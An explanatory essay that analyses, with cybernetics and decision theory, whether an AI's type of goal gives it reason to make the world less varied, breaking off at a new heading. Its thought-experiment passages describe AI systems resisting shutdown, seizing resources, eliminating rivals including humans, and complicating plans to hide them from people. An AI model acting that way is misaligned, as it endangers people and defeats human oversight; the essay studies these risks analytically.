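# How an AI's goals affect its incentive to make the world less varied

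## Variety, control and four kinds of goal

A controller is anything that acts to bring about some results rather than others, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a firm or a computer program with a goal. Its surroundings change in ways it did not choose, and it can cope with this in broadly two ways. It can acquire more responses, so that it has a suitable one for whatever happens, or it can alter the surroundings so that fewer different things happen. For example, a farmer with hilly, mixed land can learn to work each part differently, or can level the land and sow one crop. Homogenization here means the second approach, reducing the variety of the environment itself.

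People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence are interested in homogenization because a system able to reshape much of the world might find a simpler world easier to manage. How much reason it would have to simplify the world may depend on its goals. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, provides the vocabulary for stating this question precisely.

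### Ashby's model of regulation

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. A light that can show red, amber or green has a variety of three, or about 1.6 bits using base-2 logarithms.

He treated regulation as a game. First comes a disturbance, meaning a change in the environment that affects the outcome and that the controller did not choose. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a response. A table, which stands for the hard facts of the outside world, then determines the outcome. His simplest case has three disturbances, three responses and three possible outcomes, a, b and c:

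| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the regulator's goal is outcome a. It answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets a every time. It could force b or c just as reliably, since every row contains all three letters. If it loses response γ, it can still get a after disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 now leads to b or c, so at least two different outcomes will occur. If it also loses β, it can only play α. Each disturbance then leads to a different outcome, and the regulator has no control over which one occurs.

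The general result takes only a few lines to prove. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a single response never gives the same result against two disturbances. A regulator that wants as few outcomes as possible picks one outcome in the first row. To get the same outcome in the second row it has to switch to another column, and to yet another in the third. Once it has used up the columns, the next row forces it back into an old one, and a new outcome comes in. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, then, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. In logarithms, with V for variety and the subscripts O, D and R for outcome, disturbance and response:

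V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby put as "only variety can destroy variety". It is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a rectangle. Ashby was clear that it does not depend on experiment, and no new device could overturn it.

The formula shows both ways of coping. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three outcomes. To get a single outcome, a regulator must either increase its responses from three to nine or reduce the disturbances from nine to three. Similarly, in the small table, the regulator that has lost γ regains perfect control if disturbance 3 stops happening, and it needs only β if disturbance 1 is the only one that ever occurs. Removing one bit of disturbance lowers the minimum variety of outcomes exactly as much as adding one bit of response. But the law doesn't account for how difficult either change is, so it gives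 a regulator no reason to prefer reducing disturbances to learning more responses.

Nor are these the only ways out. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, adds a term K for buffering, the variety that dies away without any action by the regulator:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K

Ashby had already derived a version of this by letting each outcome appear several times in a column, so that one response works against several disturbances. His example of a passive block is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many different blows and bites to the same negligible pressure on the tissue underneath. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the popular form of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, fails when there is buffering. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements,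 yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complicated environment. So a controller with few responses is not necessarily under pressure to simplify its world.

Ashby said little about removing disturbances, though he remarked that the environment "can usually be manipulated". He wrote that a regulator too small for its task has three remedies: lowering the standard, enlarging the regulator, or finding that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to because they are related in some regular way. Finding such a regularity does not change the disturbances.

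### Three things that "less variety" can mean

Arguments about homogenization easily go wrong here, because a successful controller always reduces variety somewhere, and it matters a good deal where.

The first place a regulator can reduce variety is the outcome. Regulation consists of keeping the outcome steady despite disturbances. A good automatic pilot, for example, keeps the flight so smooth that, as Ashby observed, passengers cannot tell whether it is gusty outside. The air is still just as turbulent, and the ailerons move more than they would on a calm day. Every regulator produces constancy in the outcome it regulates, but it does not follow that every regulator tends to make the world constant.

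A controller may also reduce variety in its environment as a means of making control easier or more reliable. An airline that could calm the air along its routes, for example, would need less skilful pilots. It would lose interest in calming the air if its pilots became good enough at no extra cost.

A uniform world can also be the end product of a goal. An agent that wanted as many copies of some object as possible might fill the world with them, without ever having found variety hard to handle. We can test fairly cleanly whether an agent reduces variety to gain control by asking whether it would still do so if it could predict and manage every detail of the world without effort. This agent would, so control is not its reason. Only the airline's reason, reducing variety as a means, is an incentive to homogenize for the sake of control.

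The boundary between outcome and environment is not always sharp. The air in an air-conditioned room is the outcome for the air conditioner and the environment for someone working in the room. Scale matters too, since someone who builds a house makes a small patch of the world uniform without changing the weather.

Even a regulator whose goal is to keep something constant has some use for variety. Ashby noted that it seemed paradoxical for higher animals to have sensitive skins, and often an urge to play and explore, if variety threatens them. His answer was that some of the variety reaching an animal is information, which it can use to block the rest. A fencer without armour, for example, survives by watching his opponent closely. This is a good point but a limited one, because information about a threat is useful only while the threat exists. A fencer who could arrange never to be challenged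 would have little need for it.

### Four kinds of goal

Ashby took the goal as given and, for convenience, wrote every target as "keep the outcome constant at *a*". He warned that this did not imply immobility. For example, a searchlight tracking an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. His convention is awkward for comparing goals because it makes every goal look like a desire for a fixed outcome, and the dispute is about whether the case for homogenization depends on that desire.

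A stability-seeking goal fits the convention best. The goal is to keep some variable at or near a set value, and deviation in either direction is a loss. Someone who wants a tropical fish tank at 25 degrees is no happier at 28 than at 22. Ashby's regulators usually need to stay within a range rather than reach an exact value. For example, a mouse that escapes from a cat has survived whichever way its head is turned at the end.

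Open-ended maximizing means pursuing a quantity of which more is always better, as when a saver wants as much money as possible. The saver welcomes an upward deviation, which the fish-keeper never does.

Satisficing means accepting whatever reaches a set level, which may apply either to outcomes or to the search for options. A student who needs 50 marks to pass and cares about nothing else has a threshold goal: 51 is as good as 95, and 49 is as bad as 10. A flat-hunter who takes the first two-bedroom place under a certain rent is using a stopping rule. They might be happier in a better flat, but they stop looking. Ashby described two examples without calling them satisficing. One is the selector in a telephone exchange, which tries each line in turn and stops at the first free one. The other is a game-player who keeps a strategy as long as the payoff stays above a critical value and changes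 it when the payoff falls below.

The two senses differ in what they imply about variety. A student aiming for a pass mark has reason to care how unpredictable the exam is, because that affects the chance of failing. The flat-hunter's rule determines only when the search ends, so we can't infer from it what the flat-hunter wants from a flat or whether they would welcome unpredictable rents.

A goal can be bounded by a ceiling on its value or by a limit in time or scope, and neither kind of bound implies the other. A threshold goal is an abrupt version of a ceiling, in which all the value comes at one point. A charity that wants to fill the forty beds in a shelter gains with each bed up to the fortieth and nothing after that, but without an end date it might have reason to guard the forty indefinitely. A neighbour who agrees to water your plants, and only your plants, until Sunday has no stake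 in what happens on Monday, but the agreement puts no ceiling on how much trouble to take before then.

Real agents mix these four kinds of goal. A firm may maximize profit while its treasurer holds cash at a set level and its hiring managers take the first adequate candidate. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because the value of a less varied world differs between them, and decision theory can quantify the difference.

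### Is a simpler environment useful for almost any goal?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The usual examples are self-preservation and acquiring resources, since most goals are easier to achieve if the agent still exists and has more resources. If the thesis is right, people can predict some of the behaviour of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves without knowing those systems' final goals. It would also explain how an AI with no ill will towards people could still come into conflict with them.

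In the blog post *Simplifying the environment*, Kaj Sotala (2016) proposed adding to the list a drive to make the environment simpler, and so more predictable, in a way that suits the agent's goals. He argued that an environment with more interacting parts is harder to predict. Go is harder than chess, for example, because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the game in ways that are difficult to foresee. An agent needs less computation to navigate a simpler environment, so Sotala suggested that this drive falls under the familiar ones of acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking.

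Sotala gave several examples of this drive to make the world less varied. Programmers build layers of abstraction that hide the workings underneath. People construct buildings with a steady indoor climate and buy insurance, sometimes knowing that it costs more on average than it pays out. They are often averse to change even when it would probably do them good. Many also dislike ambiguity, which Sotala thought might be an adaptation serving this drive. Bodies keep their internal conditions constant, which arguably gives evolution a smaller space to search for useful features. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, give up expected points for moves that simplify the position.

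Few of these examples are homogenization. Controlling the indoor climate does make conditions more uniform, but only inside the building. Insurance reduces the variation in the policyholder's finances, but it does not stop houses from burning down. A layer of abstraction gives the programmer less to think about by adding something to the machine. Sotala himself noted that humans often simplify their surroundings by creating more structure. In this sense, "simpler" means easier to predict, and an environment can become easier to predict without becoming less varied. For example, a good catalogue makes a library easier to use without reducing the variety of its books.

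The AlphaGo example is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most direct because it concerns an AI system and the environment it plays in. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed the behaviour, Sotala replied that he had seen people give it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins, but had no source he could formally cite. Even a well-documented case would be hard to generalize. Winning at Go is a threshold goal, since a half-point win is still an outright win, so one would expect a player to give up points for safety. This would not show that a player who wanted as many points as possible would do the same.

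An older, more practical form of the idea comes from research on planning. That research had mostly assumed that agents exploit the regularities they find, much as Ashby's regulator looks for a pattern in its disturbances. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) pointed out that when an agent stays in one world for a long time, regularities can also be "created and maintained, rather than discovered". *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) had already sketched a classification of the kinds of stability an agent might impose, along with the trade-offs of imposing it.

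In *The Stabilization of Environments*, Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) treated this as a way to design AI systems. Sotala quotes six types of stability from the paper, which uses household examples. One example of stability of location is returning drinking glasses to the same place after every wash and keeping all the socks in one drawer. Stability of resource availability means keeping enough of whatever one's usual plans consume, ideally so reliably that one never has to consider running out. An example of stability of cues is leaving an important paper on the desk in order to see it the next morning.

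These three types change the surroundings, if only a kitchen shelf or a desk, but some of the others are closer to habits. One of the three researchers flies in to conferences as late as he can and leaves as late as he can on the last day, so that he doesn't have to study each programme. This plan is a single response that works tolerably well against many disturbances, which in Ashby's terms is a repeated entry in a column, and it doesn't make the conferences any more alike. The list therefore supports the modest conclusion that agents with limited time to think will arrange their immediate surroundings to save thinking. Extending that conclusion to the whole planet takes a further argument, about drawbacks as well as benefits.

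Sotala's own exceptions show some of the difficulty. Complexity can help in a contest. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game deliberately, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. An AI that could handle complexity better than its rivals would have reason to preserve or increase it, and one with something to hide might complicate part of its plan to keep people from following it. The commenter added other examples, including encryption, lying and squid ink. Sotala also noted that destroying things does not reliably make the world simpler. Researchers already understand much of the existing world fairly well, and an AI that wrecked it could find itself in surroundings nobody had ever studied.

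The argument is also harder to apply to very capable systems. A less varied world saves a system computation, but a system with a great deal of computing power has less need to save it. Such a system might also find it easier to remake its surroundings. It is not obvious whether the need to save computation or the difficulty of remaking the surroundings would fall faster, and Sotala's post does not settle the question.

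The commenter's main objection was that risk aversion is enough to explain insurance and the bias towards the status quo, without a new drive. An extra thousand pounds matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so an insurance policy that lowers a person's expected wealth can still raise their expected utility (the average of how much the possible results are worth to them). And if things are going tolerably well, a random change is more likely to do harm than good. Greater predictability may be only a side benefit. The commenter added that habits and conventions look like ordinary efficiency. Sotala called these good points and did not contest them.

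The objection is more serious than the friendly exchange suggests. Sotala needs a reason that holds for nearly all goals. Saving computation might be one, since any agent with finite computing power can benefit from it. But risk aversion depends on how a particular goal values gains and losses. For example, a saver who values every extra pound as much as the last would refuse the insurance that a more cautious neighbour buys.

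## Decision theory: what each goal would give up for a less variable world

Economists can measure the difference between those two savers with a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure result that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. If a gamble pays 100 on average and its certainty equivalent is 98, the agent would give up as much as 2 on average to remove the variation.

This section compares the goals using the same choice between a guaranteed result of 100 and a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 120. The units could be pounds, degrees or tonnes of wheat.

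The number measures what a steadier outcome is worth to the agent, however the agent gets it. So it is the most the agent would give up to homogenize the world for the sake of a steadier outcome. The agent would give up less if insurance, storage or better responses required a smaller sacrifice.

### Spreading a gamble without moving its average

Studying variability alone requires holding the average fixed. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, did this with the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a gamble outwards on both sides while keeping the average the same. The simplest case is replacing a sure 100 with an even chance of 80 or 120. Replacing the 80 with an even chance of 70 or 90 would spread the gamble further.

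They began with four plausible meanings of "Y is more variable than X", where X and Y have the same average:

- Y is X plus noise, and the noise averages zero whatever X turns out to be.
- Everyone who is averse to risk prefers X.
- Y has more of its probability in the tails.
- Y has the larger variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean.

Their main theorem is that the first three meanings agree if "more in the tails" is taken to include any series of mean-preserving spreads. In *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the paper, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in the proof's construction of the spreads and showed that all the paper's conclusions still hold.

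Jensen's inequality links noise to risk aversion. Let u(x) be the utility of a result x, and suppose the agent chooses whatever has the highest average utility. Utility is concave if its graph never bends upwards, so that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. If a gamble gives 80 or 120 with equal probability, its average utility is the height at the midpoint of a straight line between the graph's points at 80 and 120. A concave graph is never below that line at 100, so a sure 100 is at least as good as the gamble. In general, if u is concave, the average of u(x) is at most u of the average. The two are equal if the graph is straight, and if it is convex, bending upwards, the gamble is at least as good as the sure result. Rothschild and Stiglitz apply this at each value of X. Whatever X turns out to be, adding zero-average noise cannot raise expected utility when utility is concave,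 so it cannot raise it overall.

Variance is a less reliable guide. Our gamble has a variance of 400, while a gamble with a 90% chance of 105 and a 10% chance of 55 has the same average of 100 but a variance of only 225. An agent that wants as much as possible up to 80, and has no use for more, still prefers our gamble. Our gamble always gives it the 80 it can use, while the other gives it only 77.5 on average that it can use. This agent counts as risk-averse because its utility is concave. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking by variance matches ranking by expected utility only when utility is quadratic.

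Many goals have utility functions that are concave over some ranges of outcomes and convex over others. The same paper shows that if such a function is smooth, the agent will welcome some mean-preserving spreads and dislike others. Whether the agent likes variability therefore depends on the gamble.

### One gamble and seven goals

The table applies the gamble to seven goals. The third column gives the lowest sure result that the agent would take in its place.

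| Goal | Value of the gamble to the agent | Lowest acceptable sure result | Amount given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100, with squared loss | A loss of 400 | 80 | 20 |
| As much as possible, utility linear | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| As much as possible, utility logarithmic | Average of ln 80 and ln 120 | 97.98 | About 2 |
| Reach at least 90 | Half a chance of success | 90 | 10 |
| Reach at least 110 | Half a chance of success | 110 | None; it needs 10 more |
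| As much as possible up to 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| As much as possible up to 150 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agent with squared loss is a stability-seeker. Both results of the gamble miss its target by 20, so it loses 400 either way, the same as it would lose with a sure 80 or a sure 120. It would therefore take a sure 81 or a sure 119 over the gamble, even though the gamble's average is on target.

The linear and logarithmic agents are both open-ended maximizers. The linear agent values every unit equally, so it will not give up any to avoid variation. The logarithmic agent values equal percentage gains equally, so falling from 100 to 80 hurts it more than rising from 100 to 120 helps. If 80 and 120 are equally likely, its certainty equivalent is the square root of 80 × 120, or about 98, so it would give up about 2 units from the average of 100 to avoid the variation.

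The two threshold goals create opposite incentives. An agent that needs 90 succeeds half the time with the gamble and always with a sure 90, so it prefers the sure 90. It has no certainty equivalent, because every sure result is either a full success or a full failure. An agent that needs 110 always fails with a sure 100, so it prefers the gamble and has reason to keep the world variable. Biologists have looked for the same switch between avoiding and seeking risk in hungry animals.

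For goals with a level or a ceiling, the amount an agent would give up can mislead. An agent that needs only 75 would swap the gamble for a sure 75, giving up 25 that it has no use for. But it succeeds whichever way the gamble falls, so a steadier world wouldn't help it. We should therefore also ask whether the agent does better with a sure 100 than with the gamble. Unlike the agent that needs 75, the agent that needs 90 does better because its chance of success doubles, and the agent with a ceiling at 100 gains 10.

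For a smooth utility and a fairly small gamble, a short calculation shows what determines the amount given up. Write the result as 100 + z, where z averages zero. Near 100, u(100 + z) is roughly u + u′z + ½u″z², where u′ is the slope of the graph and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. On averaging, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes ½u″ times the variance. Giving up a sure amount g costs about u′g. Setting the two losses equal gives

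g ≈ ½ × variance × (−u″/u′)

For the logarithmic agent, −u″/u′ at 100 is 1/100, so g is about ½ × 400 × 0.01 = 2, as in the table. The formula depends only on the graph near the expected result, so it makes almost no difference whether the graph levels off far away.

Another utility function makes the same point. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)], where E means the average. In their worked example, even odds of $100 or nothing are worth about $38. For even odds of 80 or 120, the formula gives 98.01, so this agent gives up 1.99 to remove the variation. A logarithmic agent gives up 2.02, almost the same amount, although its utility has no ceiling and the other agent's utility never rises above zero. The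 two agents differ much more on other gambles. A logarithmic agent with no other wealth would pay nothing for even odds of $100 or nothing, because it treats ending up with zero as infinitely bad. If we add 1,000 to both the 80 and the 120, the logarithmic agent gives up only 0.18, while the other still gives up 1.99.

A sharp corner in the graph has a stronger effect than a gentle bend. If we shrink the gamble to 99 or 101, the logarithmic agent gives up 0.005 and the agent with a ceiling at 100 gives up 0.5, a hundred times as much. A hard limit at the expected result therefore creates a reason to remove even tiny variations. A limit at 150 has no effect until results above 150 become possible. An agent with that limit would give up 5 to avoid a gamble between 40 and 160. We can't infer much from an agent being a maximizer or having a bounded goal unless we also know the shape of its utility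 over the results it can expect.

Researchers have begun to measure certainty equivalents in language models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models, more averse to risk and more sensitive to context. The researchers think newer models are more consistent because they more often just calculate the expected value. If so, many of them behave in such games like the linear agent in the table.

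That is weak evidence about what these systems would do with real power over their surroundings. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. They also did not try to separate aversion to risk from having little use for a larger amount, and the second is what makes the agent needing only 75 look cautious.

Developers may want an AI to be risk-averse. Dhoot and colleagues study risk aversion because a risk-averse AI with unintended goals might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing far more. By the calculation above, the same risk aversion gives the AI a reason to give up something for steadier results in general. This is a drawback of the proposal but hardly a decisive one, since a dependable income might satisfy the AI without any change to the environment.

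### When the agent sees the state before it acts

So far the agent has had to accept whatever outcome the gamble produced. Often, though, an agent can observe its situation before choosing a response, as Ashby's regulator does, and this can make variation an advantage.

The economist Walter Oi showed in 1961 that a firm too small to affect the market price can earn more on average when that price varies. Suppose that making q units costs q²/2 and each unit sells at price p. Profit is pq − q²/2, which reaches its maximum of p²/2 when q equals p. At a steady price of 100, the firm earns 5,000. If the price is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the firm earns 3,200 or 7,200, an average of 5,200. The average price is still 100, but the firm earns 200 more on average because it sells more when the price is high and less when it is low.

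All of the gain comes from being able to adjust. A firm that had to commit to 100 units beforehand would take in 10,000 on average and spend 5,000, the same as at a steady price. With the average price fixed, a firm that commits first cannot do better than under certainty, because its average profit depends only on the average price. *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026), a blog post explaining Oi's argument, suggests that it might. *Uncertainty, Instability, and the Competitive Firm* (Shalit, Schmitz and Zilberman, 1982) distinguishes instability from uncertainty. A firm that knows each price before deciding faces only instability, so information can move a firm from uncertainty to instability alone.

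For any fixed output, profit plotted against price is a straight line. A firm that chooses the best output at each price is always on the highest of these lines, so its profit curve can only bend upwards. More generally, whenever the payoff from each response is a straight-line function of the state of the world, an agent that sees the state before responding will do at least as well, on average, in a more variable world. The more responses it has to choose from, the more it stands to gain. Friberg and Martensen extended Oi's result to variable input prices and to firms that have to lower their price to sell more.

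This gives an open-ended maximizer a reason to leave some variety alone, but the reason is limited in several ways. According to the blog post, Oi was careful to say that utility is lower when prices vary, even though profits are higher. This could happen if the firm's owner has logarithmic utility for profit. Such an owner values an even chance of 3,200 or 7,200 the same as a certain 4,800, and so prefers the steady 5,000, because the curvature of the utility function outweighs the benefit of flexibility.

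Oi's result also does not show that an agent able to set prices for everyone would gain by making them less stable. It explains only why a firm that benefits from price swings it does not cause would not pay to remove them. *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices* (Newbery and Stiglitz, 1982) recounts an objection by the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued that if a competitive market would stabilize by itself, nobody can make both producers and consumers better off by destabilizing prices. One way to see this is that less stable prices would change supply and sales, which would change the average price.

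Newbery and Stiglitz also point out that profits are convex in prices, whereas economists usually take production to be concave in quantities. So even a linear maximizer can have a reason to want steadiness. Suppose an agent wants as many machines as possible, values each one equally, and can make a number of them equal to the square root of its tonnes of steel. If each delivery is equally likely to be 80 or 120 tonnes and the agent can't store any, it makes as many machines on average as it would from a steady 99 tonnes. It would therefore give up about one tonne of its average delivery of 100 to make deliveries steady. This incentive comes from diminishing returns in its factory, and a warehouse might remove it with fewer resources than any change to the steel industry.

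Making one quantity more stable can also make another less stable. Suppose farmers harvest 80 or 120 units of grain, depending on the weather, and their customers always spend 10,000 in total. The price is 125 in a bad year and about 83 in a good one, so the farmers earn 10,000 either way. If a government keeps the price at 100 by storing grain in good years and releasing it in bad ones, the farmers earn 8,000 or 12,000, with the same average. Newbery and Stiglitz show that price stabilization can leave producers worse off in this way, and under some conditions consumers as well. A stability-seeking agent that removed the most visible variation around it might therefore make its own target harder to keep stable.

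### Regulation when disturbances are random

Oi's firm gains from high prices, but a regulator has nothing comparable to gain. A standard model in control theory shows what noise costs it. Let x be the distance from target, u the correction the regulator chooses after seeing x, and w a random disturbance that arrives afterwards and averages zero. The next distance is

x′ = x + u + w

and the cost in each period is x². The best correction is u = −x, which cancels the existing error. What remains is w, so the average cost is the variance of w. If w is +20 or −20 at even odds, the cost is 400 a period, the same as the squared loss in the table. If w is only +10 or −10, the cost is 100. Halving the typical size of the disturbance, its standard deviation, removes three quarters of the cost.

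Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator, and the general version allows many variables and a penalty for making corrections. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* (2009), a set of lecture slides, derives the best policy for it. That policy doesn't depend on the amount of noise, which the slides call strange, but the part of the total penalty due to noise rises in proportion to the variance. The regulator would therefore incur a smaller penalty in calm conditions than in turbulent ones, even though it would follow the same rule in both.

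Being able to predict disturbances can reduce how much a regulator gains from a less variable world. In the simple model, a regulator that knew w in advance could set u = −x − w and stay exactly on target, so it would gain nothing from reducing the variation. But if corrections are also penalized, even a disturbance that the regulator foresees causes some loss. For example, if the regulator starts on target and its loss is x′² + u², an unforeseen disturbance of 20 produces a loss of 400. If the regulator foresees the disturbance, its best response is to cancel half of it, which produces a loss of 200.

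The slides include a larger simulation with five variables, two controls and 30 periods, run 1,000 times. The average cost was 442 with no control, 424 for a plan fixed at the start, 224 for the best policy that responds to events, and 138 for a controller that knew every future disturbance in advance. Perfect prediction therefore removed more than a third of the cost left by the best responsive policy, without changing the disturbances. Some cost remained, partly because two controls cannot cancel disturbances to five variables. A highly capable regulator may therefore still have an incentive to make the world less variable, though a weaker one than a limited regulator has.

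Squared loss matters here because it penalizes every deviation, whereas many of Ashby's regulators only need to stay within a range. If any distance up to 25 is harmless, a disturbance of 20 in either direction does no harm after the usual correction, and halving it brings no benefit. Such a regulator still seeks stability, but it has no reason to make the world any less variable.

### Planning costs and the time horizon

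An agent can also have reasons to simplify its environment that don't depend on the shape of its utility function. One, which Sotala points out, is that a simpler environment takes less effort to predict. An agent that plans five moves ahead has 10⁵ = 100,000 paths to consider if each move has ten options, but only 3⁵ = 243 if each has three. If checking each path uses a thousandth of a unit, the larger search uses 100 units and the smaller one about a quarter of a unit. A linear maximizer would save as much as a regulator, even if nothing in its world were random.

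If the penalty for evaluating each path were a thousandth as large, the whole saving would be worth only about 0.1. A planner that can quickly rule out seven of the ten options also gets the benefit without changing the world. An agent does better to reduce the ways in which the world, or an opponent, can respond than to cut its own options. If the values of its own options are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten averages about 91 and the best of three averages 75. Cutting its options from ten to three would therefore lower the average value of each choice by about 16 points, in order to save a little planning.

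A stopping rule weakens this reason further. An agent that accepts the first option worth at least 75, from the same even spread, looks at about four options on average, and adding thousands more would not lengthen its search. Making the options alike might lengthen it, because if every option were worth 70, the agent would never find one it could accept.

How much an agent should give up to simplify its environment also depends on how long it expects to benefit, because the loss usually comes at once and the savings are small and come later. An agent that gives up 100 to save 2 a period breaks even after 50 periods. It would lose 60 overall if its task ended after 20 periods, but would eventually come out ahead if its task had no end date, whatever its goal. The regulator above saves 300 a period when its disturbances fall from 20 to 10, so it should give up at most 300 for that reduction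 over one period and at most 9,000 over 30 periods.

Impatience, like a short horizon, reduces what an agent would give up for a less variable world. If an agent values each period's saving 3% less than the one before, an endless saving of 2 per period is worth about 67 to it, so it won't give up 100 to get it. At 1%, the same saving is worth 200, so it will. In trained systems, patience and risk aversion may not vary independently. Dhoot and colleagues found that training for risk aversion also increased the preference for immediate reward in all four of their models. If that carried over to real decisions, the training would add to a system's incentive to make the world less variable by making it more risk-averse, but reduce that incentive by making it less patient.

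Curvature still matters when a goal has an end date. An agent that needs 90 tomorrow, and will care about nothing afterwards, has a strong reason to avoid a gamble tonight that would leave it with either 80 or 120. Some goals that sound finite also have no end date. For example, an agent might never stop checking whether its task is complete.

Even a patient agent may have reason to wait. The blog post on Oi describes how any investor who commits early risks a large loss, while one who commits late misses some of the gains. Simplifying an environment is a similar investment. Suppose it costs 100, the agent has 60 periods left, and the change is equally likely to save 4 per period or nothing. Acting at once yields an average net gain of 20. Waiting one period to learn whether the saving is real, and acting only if it is, yields 68. Waiting has the greatest advantage when the change is irreversible,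 such as destroying something the agent does not yet understand.

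## Thought experiments about maximizers, satisficers and bounded goals

The agents in those calculations chose between a few predefined options. Arguments about AI and homogenization usually concern a much more powerful agent that could rearrange a planet. Nobody has built such an agent, so the arguments are thought experiments, in which an author imagines an agent with a simple goal and works out what it would do. A thought experiment can show what a goal implies, but not how likely anyone is to build an agent with that goal.

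The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It is a linear maximizer, so it would not accept fewer paperclips on average in exchange for a steadier number. Yet the story usually ends with a world that contains little except paperclips.

### How a maximizer might make the world uniform

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will need careful design to avoid behaving harmfully. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

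In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He discussed five means that serve very many goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. An AI with mature technology could gradually colonize much of the universe by launching a single self-copying space probe, so this might be worth doing even if more resources were only slightly useful to it. Bostrom's list does not include making the environment simpler, and neither do the four drives that Omohundro (2007) described in a paper on self-improving AI (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity).

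A maximizer could still produce uniformity as a by-product. Suppose the best layout for a hectare yields 10 tonnes of paperclips a year and the next best yields 9. If all hectares are alike, the agent uses the best layout everywhere, because any other would yield at least a tonne less. If they differ, it might put a mine on one hectare and a power station on another. Its machinery could then stay quite varied for a long time, even if its paperclips were all alike.

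A paperclip maximizer would make the world uniform because it wants only as many paperclips as possible. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted as many different tunes as possible would fill the world with variety. The paperclip maximizer would not be trying to make the world easier to control, but the effect on anyone living there would be much the same. *Paperclip maximizer*, an Alignment Forum page about the thought experiment, lists variety, along with life and love, among the human values that such an AI would fail to fulfil.

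The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed more generally that when a system optimizes a function of many variables, it will often set the ones its objective doesn't depend on to extreme values. For example, suppose an agent has 100 square kilometres to divide between factories and woodland, and its goal counts only what the factories make. Each square kilometre of woodland displaces some production, so the agent leaves none. If woodland counted for half as much as factories per square kilometre, the agent would still gain by replacing all of it.

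*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post that quotes Russell, points out that this is less obvious when variables only need to take plausible values. But keeping something steady can be dangerous too, as the title indicates. Suppose an agent's goal is to make factory output vary as little as possible from day to day. It has no use for more land, but it has a reason to hold constant whatever makes output vary, such as the level of the river, the price of steel or the dates of the workers' holidays. This agent would regulate the river because its level changes, which is homogenization for the sake of control, whereas the maximizer removes woodland because it takes up space.

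A maximizer has a control-based reason to remove rivals. Bostrom argues that an agent calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats, which might include human beings. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of destroying all 100 of an agent's paperclips. The agent can expect 90 paperclips with the rival and 100 without it, so it would give up as many as 10 to remove the threat. It would do this because the rival lowers the average, not because it is averse to variability. A rival equally likely to add 20 paperclips or take 20 away would give a linear maximizer no such reason.

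Rivalry can also give a maximizer a reason to add complexity, as Sotala noted about Go. Suppose an agent wins 70% of its contests when the situation is simple and 95% when it is complicated, because its opponents then make more mistakes than it does. It should complicate the situation whenever the 25-point increase in its chance of winning is worth more than what it gives up to do so. A company with the best tax lawyers, for example, may benefit from a complicated tax code. But the advantage lasts only as long as the contest, so an agent that has won permanently no longer has this reason to add complexity.

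Bostrom's most sweeping predictions concern an agent without significant rivals or opposition. He accepts that competition among powerful agents complicates these predictions in ways nobody fully understands. A maximizer could therefore spend years making the world harder to understand before it had any reason to simplify it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this line of argument. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, quotes Pinker's view that people who fear AI are projecting a domineering male psychology onto intelligence, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and he assumes only that the AI has a goal that more resources would serve, not that it wishes to dominate anyone. Pinker's point has more force against the assumption that builders would give a powerful system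 one open-ended goal. A commenter on the same page similarly argued that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and would not combine them into a single number.

### Why a ceiling might not make an agent stop
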